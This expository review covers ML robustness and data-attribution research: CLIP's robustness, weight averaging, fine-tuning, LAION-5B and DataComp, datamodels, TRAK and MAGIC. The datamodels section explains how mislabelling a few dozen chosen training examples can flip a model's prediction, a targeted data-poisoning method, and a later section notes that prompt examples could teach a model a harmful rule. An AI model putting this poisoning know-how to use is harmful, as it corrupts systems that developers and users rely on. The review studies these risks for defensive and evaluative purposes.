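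$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the familiar test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed test, and β gives the trend's prediction.

Suppose a certain change halves a typical model's odds of labelling a picture correctly. A model that gets 80% right on the familiar test has odds of 4 to 1, so the trend predicts odds of 2 to 1 on the changed test, or 66.7%. Two models might then compare as follows:

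| Model | Familiar test | Changed test | Trend's prediction | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 66.7% | +8.3 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 81.8% | −5.8 points |

A is more robust, even though B scores higher on the changed test. Taori and colleagues also fitted their line on a scale based on odds, to account for the 100% limit on accuracy.

A technique can improve this measure while making a model worse. If it lowers accuracy on both tests, but more on the familiar one, the model may rise above the line. This happened with the adversarially trained models that did poorly on video frames. Taori and colleagues therefore also compared each model's accuracy on the changed test with and without the technique.

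Few models passed both checks. Among the more accurate models, the main ones above the line had trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet set, and they were only one or two points above the line on new collections of pictures. More data wasn't enough by itself, since one model trained on 300 million Google images was 1.1 points above the line but another trained on the same images was slightly below it.

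### Why CLIP held up

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was the first model to beat the trend by a wide margin on many kinds of change. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, whereas CLIP loses about 6. People do about equally well on both sets, so the new pictures aren't simply harder to recognise.

CLIP has one network for pictures and another for text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a caption for each possible class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and chooses the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples from the test's own training set.

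CLIP therefore differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, and any of them might have made it robust. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Schmidt and his co-authors tested five possible causes:

- the number of training pictures
- the kinds of pictures
- the use of captions in training
- the use of captions in testing
- the contrastive training method, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart

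The researchers could rule out the number of images as the cause because earlier experiments had shown that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but keeps the model on the same trend line.

Captions were harder to rule out because no suitable dataset had both captions and reliable class labels. The researchers made one by tracing 463,622 ImageNet pictures back to the photo-sharing site Flickr and recovering their original titles, descriptions and tags. They then trained one model on the captions and another on the class labels, using the same pictures and kind of image network. Both followed roughly the same trend, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness. Starting with CLIP's text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

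The next experiment used nearly 15 million captioned Flickr photographs that were known to produce a robust CLIP model. The researchers first trained a network on the photographs alone. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further for a specific task) on the 11% of photographs whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. They used the captions only to find these names.

| Training on the Flickr photographs | ImageNet | Average on changed tests |
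|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures first, then class names | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness, although one had hardly used language. Changing the captions used in testing made no real difference, and contrastive training on ImageNet pictures gave little or no robustness. The researchers concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from the kinds of pictures it had trained on. Captions helped indirectly, because they let OpenAI use varied web pictures without paying people to label them.

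This is good evidence against language as the cause. It is weaker evidence about what makes a training set good, since the Flickr photographs differ from ImageNet in many ways besides variety. The researchers also couldn't repeat the experiments on OpenAI's private data, and their own models were much less accurate than CLIP.

The trend line may also somewhat overstate CLIP's robustness. Models trained on ImageNet have an advantage on the ImageNet test that they lose on other datasets. CLIP never had that advantage, so its accuracy may fall less partly because it starts lower. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, which Schmidt co-wrote, avoids the usual terms "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" for this reason. The measure still shows that CLIP loses less accuracy between tests, but it doesn't show how CLIP would do on data equally unfamiliar to both kinds of model.

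### Whether CLIP had seen the test pictures

A simpler explanation for CLIP's success is that its enormous training set contained pictures much like the test pictures. A model trained on thousands of sketches of lemons does not need to generalise very far to recognise another.

Brendel's group checked this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). For each test set, the researchers removed the training pictures that resembled it more closely than ImageNet's own pictures did, then trained CLIP models on the rest. The models lost little accuracy and still handled the changed tests far better than ImageNet models with comparable performance. Very similar training pictures therefore could not account for all of CLIP's success.

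The result fits the conclusion that varied training data matters, but a weaker form of the objection may still hold. The reduced training set could still include many sketches, as long as none was too similar to a test sketch. A model trained on it may have learned about sketches as a category, which is useful but different from handling something entirely new.

Older tests are becoming less useful for settling this because models now train on so much of the web that they have already seen most ordinary kinds of picture. *LAION-C* (2025), another project involving Brendel, is a test of performance on unfamiliar data designed for models trained at that scale. Its acknowledgements credit Open Philanthropy with funding his part.

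### Averaging two sets of weights

Developers often fine-tune a general model like CLIP for a particular job. Fine-tuning usually makes the model better at that job but can remove some of the robustness that made it attractive.

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, which appeared a month before Schmidt's grant, offers a simple remedy. Keep a copy of the original model, fine-tune another copy, and average the two:

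$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

The original model's parameters, or weights, are θ₀, and the fine-tuned model's are θ₁. The setting α, between 0 and 1, determines how much of each to use. If a weight is 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 afterwards, an α of 0.5 makes it 0.4. The result is a single model the same size as the original, so it takes no more computation to run.

The researchers tried this with a large CLIP model and five changed versions of the ImageNet test, including sketches, artworks and household objects photographed from odd angles:

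| Model | ImageNet | Average on five changed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNet | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Equal average of the two | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by almost ten points on the familiar test but lowered it by about five on the changed tests. The averaged model kept the gain and did better on the changed tests than either of the models it combined. On six further tests, including satellite pictures, wildlife photographs and video frames, the method scored between 1.7 and 23.2 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on the corresponding familiar tests never fell by more than 0.3 points.

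This result is surprising because averaging two networks that started training from different random weights normally gives a network that does no better than guessing. Here the fine-tuned model started from the original, and every mixture of the two remained accurate. The two models also make different mistakes. When the researchers fine-tuned only the last layer, which is easier to analyse, the original model was more confident on changed pictures and the fine-tuned one was more confident on familiar ones. The average could therefore often match the prediction of whichever model was more likely to be right. The researchers could not fully explain why averaging whole networks works.

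They also found that two fine-tuned models that differed mainly in the size of their training steps scored within 0.3 points of each other on ImageNet, but as much as 8 points apart on changed pictures. A developer who tested them only on familiar data would have had little reason to prefer the more reliable one. Averaging reduced this risk. An α of 0.5 came close to the best result in most experiments, so developers can choose it without unfamiliar test data.

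The 2021 experiments covered only image classification. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same averaging to language models solving mathematics problems. Fine-tuning makes these models more accurate on the first attempt, but earlier versions produce more varied attempts. Averaging kept much of both advantages. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, it raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct. The technique is therefore useful beyond image classification, but producing varied solutions is a different goal from robustness to unfamiliar data.

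### How fine-tuning distorts learned features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and their co-authors proposed an explanation for the damage. A network's earlier layers turn an input into features, which are measurements that help with many tasks, and its last layer combines these into an answer. Someone adapting the network can train every layer, or keep the features fixed and train only the last layer.

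A very small model shows what can go wrong. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, combines them into one feature, and multiplies that feature by v:

$$\text{output} = v\,(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$$

Suppose the correct answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂. Earlier training has found a perfect feature, with b₁ and b₂ both equal to 1, so the model only needs to learn that v is 2. But x₂ is zero in all the new training examples.

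If v is the only number that can change, training sets it to 2, and the model is right everywhere. Full fine-tuning starts with v at zero, say, and adjusts v and b₁ together. It never changes b₂, because b₂ has no effect on the answer when x₂ is zero. With very small training steps, v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −1. Training stops when v × b₁ reaches 2, and both conditions hold when v is about 1.25 and b₁ is about 1.60. The model's output is then:

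$$2x_1 + 1.25x_2$$

The model gives the correct answer for every training example, but it gives too little weight to x₂. Training v and b₁ at the same time caused this error. Both contributed to fitting the training data, so v never reached 2, the value required for unfamiliar data.

Kumar and his co-authors proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. If the features are perfect and the last layer starts from random values, full fine-tuning leaves some error on unfamiliar data at every point in training, so stopping early doesn't avoid it. Training only the last layer gives no such error.

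This suggested a two-stage remedy, which trains the last layer first and then the whole network. In the small model, the first stage sets v to 2, which leaves no error, so the second stage does not change the good feature. When the features are imperfect, the second stage can still improve them, but the researchers' proof that the remedy works covers only perfect features.

They then tested the three methods on real networks. The averages below cover six familiar datasets and ten unfamiliar ones:

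| Method | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Train the whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train only the last layer | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the last layer, then the whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The two-stage method did better than full fine-tuning on all ten unfamiliar datasets. The largest gain was for models that learned to recognise objects in sketches and were then tested on photographs, paintings and clip art. Their accuracy rose from 55.5% to 80.7%. For satellite pictures, the method raised accuracy in Africa and Europe from 32.0% to 36.8%, but lowered it from 56.5% to 51.8% in North America, where the training pictures came from.

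The researchers also measured how much the features changed. In a test with animal pictures, full fine-tuning changed the features of familiar pictures only about 13% more than those of unfamiliar ones. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but one this small is weak evidence for it. The two-stage method changed the features of both groups roughly a twentieth as much as full fine-tuning did, which is stronger evidence.

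The theory also predicts when full fine-tuning should do better than training only the last layer. With features from a weaker starting model, full fine-tuning scored 71% on unfamiliar animals, compared with 66% for last-layer training. It also did better when the new pictures closely resembled the old ones. A developer who has a poor starting model or expects only a small change in the data should therefore not train the last layer alone.

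Schmidt's group found a similar pattern in experiments with CLIP. Training only the last layer gave an average accuracy of 72.6% on the changed tests, four points better than full fine-tuning but below the original model's 73.4%. Both remedies address the same problem, one by protecting the features during training and the other by recovering some of them afterwards.

### Language models under shift

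Results from images may not hold for text. Researchers working on image classification and on finding answers in a passage had noticed that large pretrained models that needed less training data for a task also did better on unfamiliar examples. If this held generally, a developer could improve robustness by making models learn from less data.

Liu, Kumar, Percy Liang and Jia (2022) tested the idea for language models in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* They compared models that reached the same accuracy on familiar data after training on different amounts of it, across three tasks and 14 datasets. To vary how much data a model needed, they made it larger, adapted it to the task in a different way, or gave it more general training beforehand.

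Models that needed less data tended to have better average robustness for some combinations of task and method, but not for others. On individual datasets, models that needed more data were sometimes more robust. Liu and colleagues concluded that general improvements in learning were unlikely to make language models robust everywhere, and that developers might still have to make decisions for each task.

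This result is discouraging for a safety funder hoping for methods that would carry over to untested systems and situations. It doesn't contradict the work on CLIP, which compared training sets rather than learning speeds. But it is a reason not to assume that a successful approach for images will have an equivalent for text.

### LAION-5B and DataComp

If training data determines robustness, researchers need to be able to study that data. In 2022 they mostly couldn't, because OpenAI and Google kept the datasets used to train their image-text models private.

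Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) released *LAION-5B*, a public collection of 5.85 billion pairs of pictures and text, about 2.3 billion of them in English. Schmidt was one of the project's senior contributors. LAION is a non-profit research group. The dataset contains web links and descriptions, not the pictures themselves. The researchers started with about 50 billion pictures from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and the descriptions that websites supply for people who can't see the pictures. They used CLIP to measure how well each description matched its picture, and removed about 90% of the pairs.

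Models trained on the data roughly reproduced CLIP's results. A large model trained on the English pairs scored 75.2% on ImageNet, compared with 75.6% for OpenAI's version. It scored almost four points higher on sketches and about four points lower on household objects.

In *DataComp*, Schmidt and his co-authors fixed the model and the training procedure and asked participants for better data, whereas machine-learning competitions usually fix the data and ask for a better model. Participants could choose from 12.8 billion pairs or bring their own. The smallest version of the task took about four hours on one graphics processor and the largest about 40,000 hours, so a university group could take part without a company's budget.

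The researchers' best selection kept only 1.4 billion pairs, choosing pictures that resembled ImageNet's training pictures and had closely matching captions. A model trained on these pairs reached 79.2% on ImageNet, 3.7 percentage points above OpenAI's CLIP trained with the same amount of computation. This selection method favours the ImageNet test, but average accuracy across 38 varied tests also rose, from 62.1% with no selection to 66.3%.

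Training on the selected pairs instead of all 12.8 billion raised ImageNet accuracy by 6.9 points and average accuracy on six changed versions of the test by 6.7, so the gap between the two scores hardly changed. DataComp's models are more robust than ordinary ImageNet models, but choosing the data more carefully seems to have improved their accuracy in general without reducing the drop on unfamiliar pictures.

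### The case against releasing the data

That result illustrates the main objection to this line of work as AI safety research. Better training data makes models more capable, and an open dataset gives that capability to anyone with enough computing power. Developers used parts of LAION-5B to train Stable Diffusion, a publicly available program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Google researchers used an earlier, smaller LAION dataset in training Imagen, another image generator.

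Schuhmann and colleagues replied that keeping such data private also creates risks. Companies were already training on similar collections, one of which had 6.6 billion pairs, and outside researchers could not examine the data for the causes of bad behaviour. This is a reasonable answer to the criticism that LAION-5B advanced the state of the art. It is less convincing about misuse, because a capability held by a few companies is easier to control than one that anybody can copy.

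The researchers strongly recommended using LAION-5B only for academic research, and advised against using it in deployed products without careful study. But the recommendation had no practical force, and in the same paper they presented Stable Diffusion as evidence of the dataset's value and thanked Stability AI, the company behind the model, for financial support.

The objection applies less strongly to fine-tuning methods. Averaging weights added 0.6 points to a fine-tuned CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy and 8.3 points to its accuracy on changed tests, so it mainly improved robustness. Schmidt and his co-authors still acknowledged that the method could prolong the harms of the models it improves, including their use in surveillance. The 2025 work on language models gives this concern some support, because an averaged model reached higher accuracy from further training with less data, which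 is a gain in capability.

In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse images. The LAION team had used an automatic filter for illegal content but had warned that such filters were "far from perfect". The team had kept other offensive material, with warning labels, so that researchers could study it. Critics had already found pornography and racial slurs in LAION's earlier dataset, so the team knew that web data on this scale was dangerous to release.

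LAION withdrew the dataset after the Stanford report. In August 2024 it released a new version, after removing links that child-protection organisations had helped identify. It could not recall copies already downloaded or undo the training of existing models. The discovery supports the paper's argument that outsiders can inspect open data, but the inspection came more than a year after the original release.

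DataComp's team had taken more precautions before that report appeared. They removed about 19% of the downloaded pairs as unsafe, blurred faces, and published a digital fingerprint of each picture so that users could tell if it was later replaced. They also acknowledged that an index of public web pictures was still a risk. LAION-5B's acknowledgements, unlike DataComp's, do not name Open Philanthropy. It isn't clear whether the foundation's staff considered the risks of releasing web data when they decided to support Schmidt.

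## Experiments that change the training data

Schmidt's group compared whole datasets to find out what made CLIP robust. Mądry's laboratory at MIT, which received the largest grant, spent much of the following years on data attribution, which means identifying the individual training examples that lead a model to a particular answer.

The obvious way to measure a training example's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes. Doing this for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures would take at least 50,000 training runs. In practice it would take many times more, because two models trained on the same pictures often classify individual test pictures differently, and this random variation can hide the effect of a single example.

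### Datamodels

The method in *Datamodels* removes many examples at once and works out their separate effects afterwards. For one test picture, it goes as follows:

1. Choose a random subset of the training pictures, such as half of them.
2. Train a model from scratch on that subset.
3. Show the model the test picture and record the margin, which is its score for the correct label minus its highest score for any wrong label. The model is right if the margin is positive.
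4. Repeat with many other random subsets.
5. Fit a linear function that predicts the margin from the list of pictures included.

Suppose there are only five training pictures, A to E, and each run uses three of them:

| Run | Pictures used | Margin on the test picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 4 |
| 2 | A, B, D | 4 |
| 3 | A, B, E | 2 |
| 4 | A, C, E | 1 |
| 5 | B, C, E | −1 |

Swapping C for D makes no difference, so the two are worth the same. Swapping C for E lowers the margin by 2. Runs 3 and 4 show that B is worth 1 more than C, and runs 4 and 5 show that A is worth 2 more than B. Only one set of weights fits all five runs:

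$$\text{margin} = 3A + B - 2E$$

Each letter stands for 1 if the picture is included and 0 if it isn't. C and D have a weight of zero. The function can predict the results of runs that nobody has carried out. Training on C, D and E should give a margin of −2, which is a wrong answer. Training on all five should give 2, but leaving out A should lower this to −1, so the correct answer depends on A.

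Real margins vary randomly and never fit this neatly. The researchers therefore used far more runs and looked for the weights w that come closest overall:

$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(w\cdot \mathbf{1}_{S_i} - f(x;S_i)\right)^2 + \lambda\|w\|_1$$

There are m runs. Run i uses the subset Sᵢ, which the function receives as a list of ones and zeros, and f(x; Sᵢ) is the margin recorded for the test picture x. The last term penalizes the total size of the weights, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that a prediction depends on only a few of the training pictures. Fitting the function to 300,000 runs without the penalty gave worse predictions than fitting it to 10,000 runs with the penalty.

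The main CIFAR-10 experiment used 300,000 models, each trained on half the training pictures. The same models could be used for every test picture, since each model can label all of them. Training one model took 17 seconds on a single graphics processor, so training all 300,000 would take about a week on a machine with eight. Including those trained on other subset sizes and on a second dataset of satellite pictures, there were about four million models in total.

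On new random subsets, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. Each actual margin was an average over 100 models trained on the same subset, so the method predicts the average result of a training procedure, and a single model may behave differently. The researchers said they had little reason to expect a linear function to work this well.

A linear function assigns each training picture a fixed value, which can mislead when pictures can substitute for one another. Suppose a test picture shows a plane against a blue sky, and the training set has dozens of similar pictures. Large subsets nearly always contain enough of these that removing any one seems to make no difference, although removing them all would. Small subsets sometimes leave out most of the group, which reveals its combined effect, but they can obscure the effect of a few unusual pictures. The researchers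 therefore repeated the experiment with subsets ranging from 10% to 75% of the data.

They also tried a harder test, removing between 10 and 1,280 chosen pictures from the full training set. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for the satellite pictures. The datamodels were fitted only to random subsets, so these results are better evidence of their usefulness than the 0.99.

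### How easily a prediction changes

Once the weights are known, it is easy to look for the smallest group of training pictures whose removal would make the model misclassify a test picture. The researchers did this for 300 CIFAR-10 test pictures. For about half, removing 250 or fewer well-chosen pictures (at most 0.5% of the training set) was enough. For a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough, while the best of the other methods they tried needed more than 600 to reach the same fraction.

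As a check, models were retrained without the chosen pictures, and they got the test picture wrong in over 90% of cases. The group sizes are upper bounds, because a smaller group might also work. Attacks on finished classifiers have the same limitation.

Mislabeling training pictures was more damaging than removing them. For half the test pictures, mislabeling 35 chosen training pictures was enough to change the model's answer. Someone who tampered with less than 0.1% of the training data could therefore change how a model labels a particular picture, provided they knew which examples to alter.

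The weights also showed that CIFAR-10's training set contains near-copies of some test pictures. For each test picture, the researchers took the ten training pictures with the largest weights and asked nine people which of them came from the same scene as the test picture. For about 10% of the test pictures, most of the nine found at least one match. Scores on CIFAR-10 may therefore be somewhat too high, because models train on these near-copies. RobustBench's robustness rankings also use CIFAR-10, but the effect on accuracy under attack could be different.

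### TRAK

Nobody could train hundreds of thousands of copies of a large model. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) estimated similar scores from only a few models. It also came from Mądry's laboratory, and its acknowledgements name Open Philanthropy.

TRAK treats a trained network as if it were a much simpler model, for which statisticians already had a good formula:

1. For each training example, compute the gradient, which here means how the model's output on that example would respond to a small change in each parameter. Near the end of training, a linear function of the parameters built from these gradients roughly matches the network.
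2. Shorten each gradient, which may have millions of entries, by multiplying it by a random matrix. This nearly preserves how similar any two gradients are.
3. Apply the formula for removing an example from a logistic regression, a standard linear method for choosing between two labels.
4. Repeat for several models trained on different random subsets, and average the results.
5. Set small scores to zero and shrink the rest slightly.

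For a single model, the third step gives the scores for a test example z as:

$$\tau(z) = \phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}Q$$

Here φ(z) is the shortened gradient of the test example, and Φ contains the shortened gradients of all the training examples. A training example scores high if its gradient resembles the test example's, because learning from one then affects the other. The middle term gives less weight to resemblances that most of the data share. Q multiplies each score by one minus the probability the model gives to that training example's correct label. This multiplier is 0.01 for an example the model labels correctly with 99% confidence and 0.4 for one at 60%, because the model has more left to learn from the second.

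To test the scores, Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random subsets of half the training data. They checked how well TRAK ranked the subsets by their effect on each of 2,000 test examples. On CIFAR-10, and on a language task about whether a sentence answers a question, TRAK could match datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. A speedup of that size would cut a 59-day job on one processor, such as training the 300,000 CIFAR-10 models, to between about 1.4 and 14 hours.

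This made attribution practical for ImageNet classifiers, CLIP models and a language model with 300 million parameters. But the test measures only whether a method ranks the subsets in the right order, so a method could score perfectly and still be badly wrong about how much each subset matters.

### Attribution in 2025 and 2026

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) improved considerably on TRAK. They were again working at MIT on the problem they had studied in *Datamodels*. They removed random 1% portions of the CIFAR-10 training set and compared predicted losses with the losses of retrained models. The correlation was 0.96 for their method and 0.25 for existing ones.

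Ilyas and Engstrom included TRAK in their comparison, but the 0.25 doesn't contradict TRAK's earlier results, which came from a different kind of test. Park and colleagues removed half the data and averaged over five models, while Ilyas and Engstrom removed much less and studied a single model. They fixed that model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples, so any difference after retraining must come from the change in the data.

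MAGIC gives every training example a weight of 1 and calculates how the final output would respond to a slight change in each weight. TRAK estimates this from finished models, whereas MAGIC follows the effect back through every step of training. If MAGIC calculated that the margin in the five-picture case rises by 3 per unit of A's weight, it would predict that removing A lowers the margin by 3.

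Following training backwards normally means storing every intermediate version of the model, which would take an enormous amount of space. *GUILD* (2026) explains that MAGIC uses a procedure called REPLAY, which stores only some versions and reruns the steps in between when it needs the others. The GUILD project uses the same method to decide what data to collect for systems that learn by imitating demonstrations.

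Ilyas and Engstrom also tested MAGIC on Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions. The correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than random guessing. However, fine-tuning uses far less data than training a language model from scratch. The method also works only if training responds smoothly to small changes in the data. Many standard training procedures do not, but developers can often modify them so that they do.

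The remaining obstacle is compute. According to Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, one pass of REPLAY takes about as much compute as training the model, and MAGIC needs a separate pass for every prediction. One pass is little compute for someone investigating a single strange answer. But covering all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, as the original datamodels did, would take 60,000 passes, which is only modestly less compute than 300,000 trainings on half the data.

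Chen and colleagues, including Ilyas, reduced the number of passes by measuring mixtures of predictions. One pass can measure the data's influence on, say, twice the first prediction minus the third. A well-chosen set of mixtures gives estimates for all the predictions, though each pass then needs an extra forward calculation. The best mixtures depend on the purpose, since some recover the influence scores more accurately and others better predict what happens after retraining. Both versions beat the available alternatives on CIFAR-10 and on a language model with 92 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

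Attribution for large language models is much less settled. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, 2025) compared existing methods on choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased text, and finding the source of a fact. No method was best at all three, and simpler techniques were sometimes competitive. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when developers removed or reweighted examples.

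In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) work backwards from a text the model has produced. They adjust the model towards and away from that text, then check which training examples it predicts better or worse. This avoids retraining, but they still call attribution a "fundamental open problem". *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes judging methods by whether they help developers make decisions about pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. By that standard, even a near-perfect correlation on CIFAR-10 would do little to show that a method is useful.

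### Learning a function from a prompt

Language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. With a commercial model, it is hard to tell whether the model has learned something new or recognised a task from its training data. To avoid this problem, Garg, Tsipras (by then at Stanford) and colleagues (2022) controlled the training data completely. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, they trained small transformers from scratch on invented arithmetic, with no text.

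Each prompt contains examples of an unstated rule. With two input numbers, the rule might be to double the first and subtract the second. The prompt would then show that (1, 0) gives 2 and (0, 1) gives −1, and end with (3, 1), for which the correct answer is 5. In the main experiment, each input had 20 numbers and each rule had 20 random weights. The transformer had 9.5 million parameters and was trained on 32 million prompts, each with a new rule.

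The natural comparison is least squares, the standard way to fit a linear rule to data. No method can do better on this task. With 20 examples, there are as many equations as unknown weights, so least squares recovers the rule exactly. On a scale where always answering zero gives an average error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40.

The transformer could not have done this by remembering rules, because even the closest of the 32 million rules from training would give an error of about 0.2 on a new one. In another experiment, the researchers used only 10,000 different rules in training. The closest of those would give an error of about 0.5, yet the transformer did nearly as well as before.

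Garg and colleagues then trained separate transformers on other kinds of rule:

| Kind of rule | Examples in the prompt | Transformer's error | Error of a standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with 20 weights | 40 | 0.0006 | 0 (least squares) |
| Linear, with only 3 weights that are not zero | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
| Decision tree with four levels | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost) |
| Small neural network | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (training such a network on the examples) |

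Lasso is least squares with the same kind of penalty on weights that datamodels use. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, and XGBoost is a widely used program for learning such trees. The transformer had a large lead on trees partly because it had trained on millions of trees from the same source, while XGBoost had only the 100 examples in the prompt. These trees check only whether a number is positive or negative, and XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when the researchers gave it just the signs.

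The researchers also changed the prompts after training on linear rules. When every example had one pattern of plus and minus signs and the question had another, the error with 40 examples rose only to 0.004. Tripling the size of the inputs raised it to 0.58. That is more than 100 times the original error even after allowing for the larger answers, so the transformer had not learned a version of least squares that works for all inputs. Larger models were usually more accurate under such changes. Garg and colleagues acknowledged that it was still unclear how far commercial language models learn in this way.

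Their acknowledgements state that Open Philanthropy funded Tsipras. His 2021 grant therefore has a clear credit after all.

### How well this fits "adversarial robustness"

The best argument that this work closely fits the purpose Open Philanthropy gave for Mądry's grant is that attackers can tamper with training data as well as with a model's inputs. Developers collect much of their data from the public web, where strangers can add to it, and the result with 35 wrong labels shows that a targeted attack might need little tampering. Attribution could also help a defender trace a suspicious answer to the examples behind it, and Park and colleagues list finding poisoned or mislabelled data among its uses.

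The work also follows from the laboratory's earlier research on why adversarial examples exist. In 2019, Mądry, Tsipras, Santurkar and their co-authors traced them to patterns in the data that predict labels well but are easily disrupted. If that is right, anyone building a robust model needs to know which training examples it learns those patterns from.

However, none of the main attribution results measures accuracy under attack. *TRAK* and *MAGIC* test predictions about removing random examples, whereas an attacker would choose the examples for which the predictions fail. *Datamodels* comes closer, because it searches for damaging changes and checks them by retraining, but an attacker using this method would need the whole training set and a lot of computing power.

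Attribution is now also used to choose better training data, which raises the same concern about capabilities as DataComp. Among the kinds of research in Open Philanthropy's fellowship advice, attribution fits interpretability better than reliability. It is easier to defend as AI safety research in general than as the robustness research named in the grant.

Open Philanthropy gave Tsipras's grant the same purpose as Mądry's, but the experiment on in-context learning is even less closely related to that purpose. Garg and colleagues tested the model on altered prompts but did not search for prompts that would make it fail. The experiment does suggest a possible security risk. If examples in a prompt can teach a model a new rule, anyone who can write part of the prompt may be able to teach it a harmful one.

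## Comparing models with people: perception studies and opinion surveys

Some claims about models need evidence from people. Brendel's group in Tübingen ran experiments with human participants to test whether an explanation helps someone understand a network. Santurkar and her colleagues used opinion polls to test whether a language model's answers resemble the public's.

### Pictures of what a unit responds to

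An image network contains thousands of units, each of which responds more strongly to some patterns than to others. To find out what a unit responds to, researchers often make a feature visualisation. They start with random noise and repeatedly change the pixels to raise the unit's response. An adversarial attack uses much the same search to raise the model's error. Raw visualisations look noisy, so researchers add rules that favour more natural pictures.

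Supporters of the method thought these synthetic images isolate what makes a unit respond. A photograph of a dog does this less easily because it shows the eyes and the face together.

Brendel's group first tested the images in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw examples that a unit in GoogLeNet responded to strongly and others that it responded to weakly, then chose which of two new photographs the unit would respond to more strongly. The ten people in the main experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualisations as examples and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs. With no examples, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

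The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that they ranked first. A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking, and experts did no better than other participants.

The photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the two test pictures were also photographs. The researchers replied that people mainly want to know how a network handles real pictures. That is a good answer for practical use, but feature visualisations might still be better at showing which part of a picture matters.

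### Covering part of a photograph

The group tested that possibility in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that a unit responded to strongly and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. One square reduced the unit's response as much as possible, and the other left it as high as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that the unit still responded to strongly. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eyes should pick the copy that leaves the eyes visible.

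The researchers recruited 323 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and two of the researchers also took the test. The main results come from 50 online participants in each of five conditions, all of whom had passed checks for attention and effort:

| Examples shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the key part | 66% to 67% |
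| None | 60% |

Simple rules that ignored the unit did almost as well. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object gave 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area.

These percentages overstate how much participants knew, since guessing alone gives 50%. If participants either know an answer or guess, an accuracy of 67% means knowing 34% of the answers, and 60% means knowing 20%. On this rough reading, feature visualisations helped with about one question in seven.

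The two researchers scored only one to six points higher than the participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The task may explain some of them, because a square of fixed size can't neatly cover every feature and the two squares sometimes had similar effects on the unit. But the same difficulty applied to the photographs, so the comparison doesn't support the claim that synthetic images are better at showing causes.

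### Larger and newer models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, which Brendel's group wrote with support from his 2021 grant, tested whether larger models are easier to understand. There was reason to hope they would be, because a larger network has more units and can give each pattern a unit of its own, and models trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's.

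They compared nine models, using the same kind of task as in the first study. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million pictures. More than 1,900 online participants gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those passed every quality check.

None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Participants scored about 80% for every model when the examples were photographs. With feature visualisations, they tended to do worse on the models that classified pictures more accurately.

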